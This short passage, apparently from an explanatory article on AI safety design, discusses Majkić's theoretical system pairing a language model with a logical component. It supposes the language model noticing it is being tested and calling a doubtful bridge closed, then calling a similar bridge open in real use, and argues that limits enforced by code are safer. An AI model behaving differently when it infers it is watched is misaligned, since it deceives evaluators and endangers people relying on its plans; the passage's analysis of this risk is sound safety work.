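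Majkić acknowledges that his design is still theoretical. He proposes including a language model to handle language and common sense, which would bring back the learned self-knowledge that the logical part was supposed to replace. The language model might infer that it was being tested and describe a doubtful bridge as closed, then describe a similar bridge as open in real use. The logical part would contain no entry about tests and would approve each plan correctly given the description it received.

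A limit is safer when enforcing it doesn't depend on the model's description of its circumstances. Code can count calls, cap the courier's speed or cut the motor at a fixed battery level regardless of what the model has inferred. "Never cross an unsafe bridge" is different because something first has to decide whether the bridge is safe.
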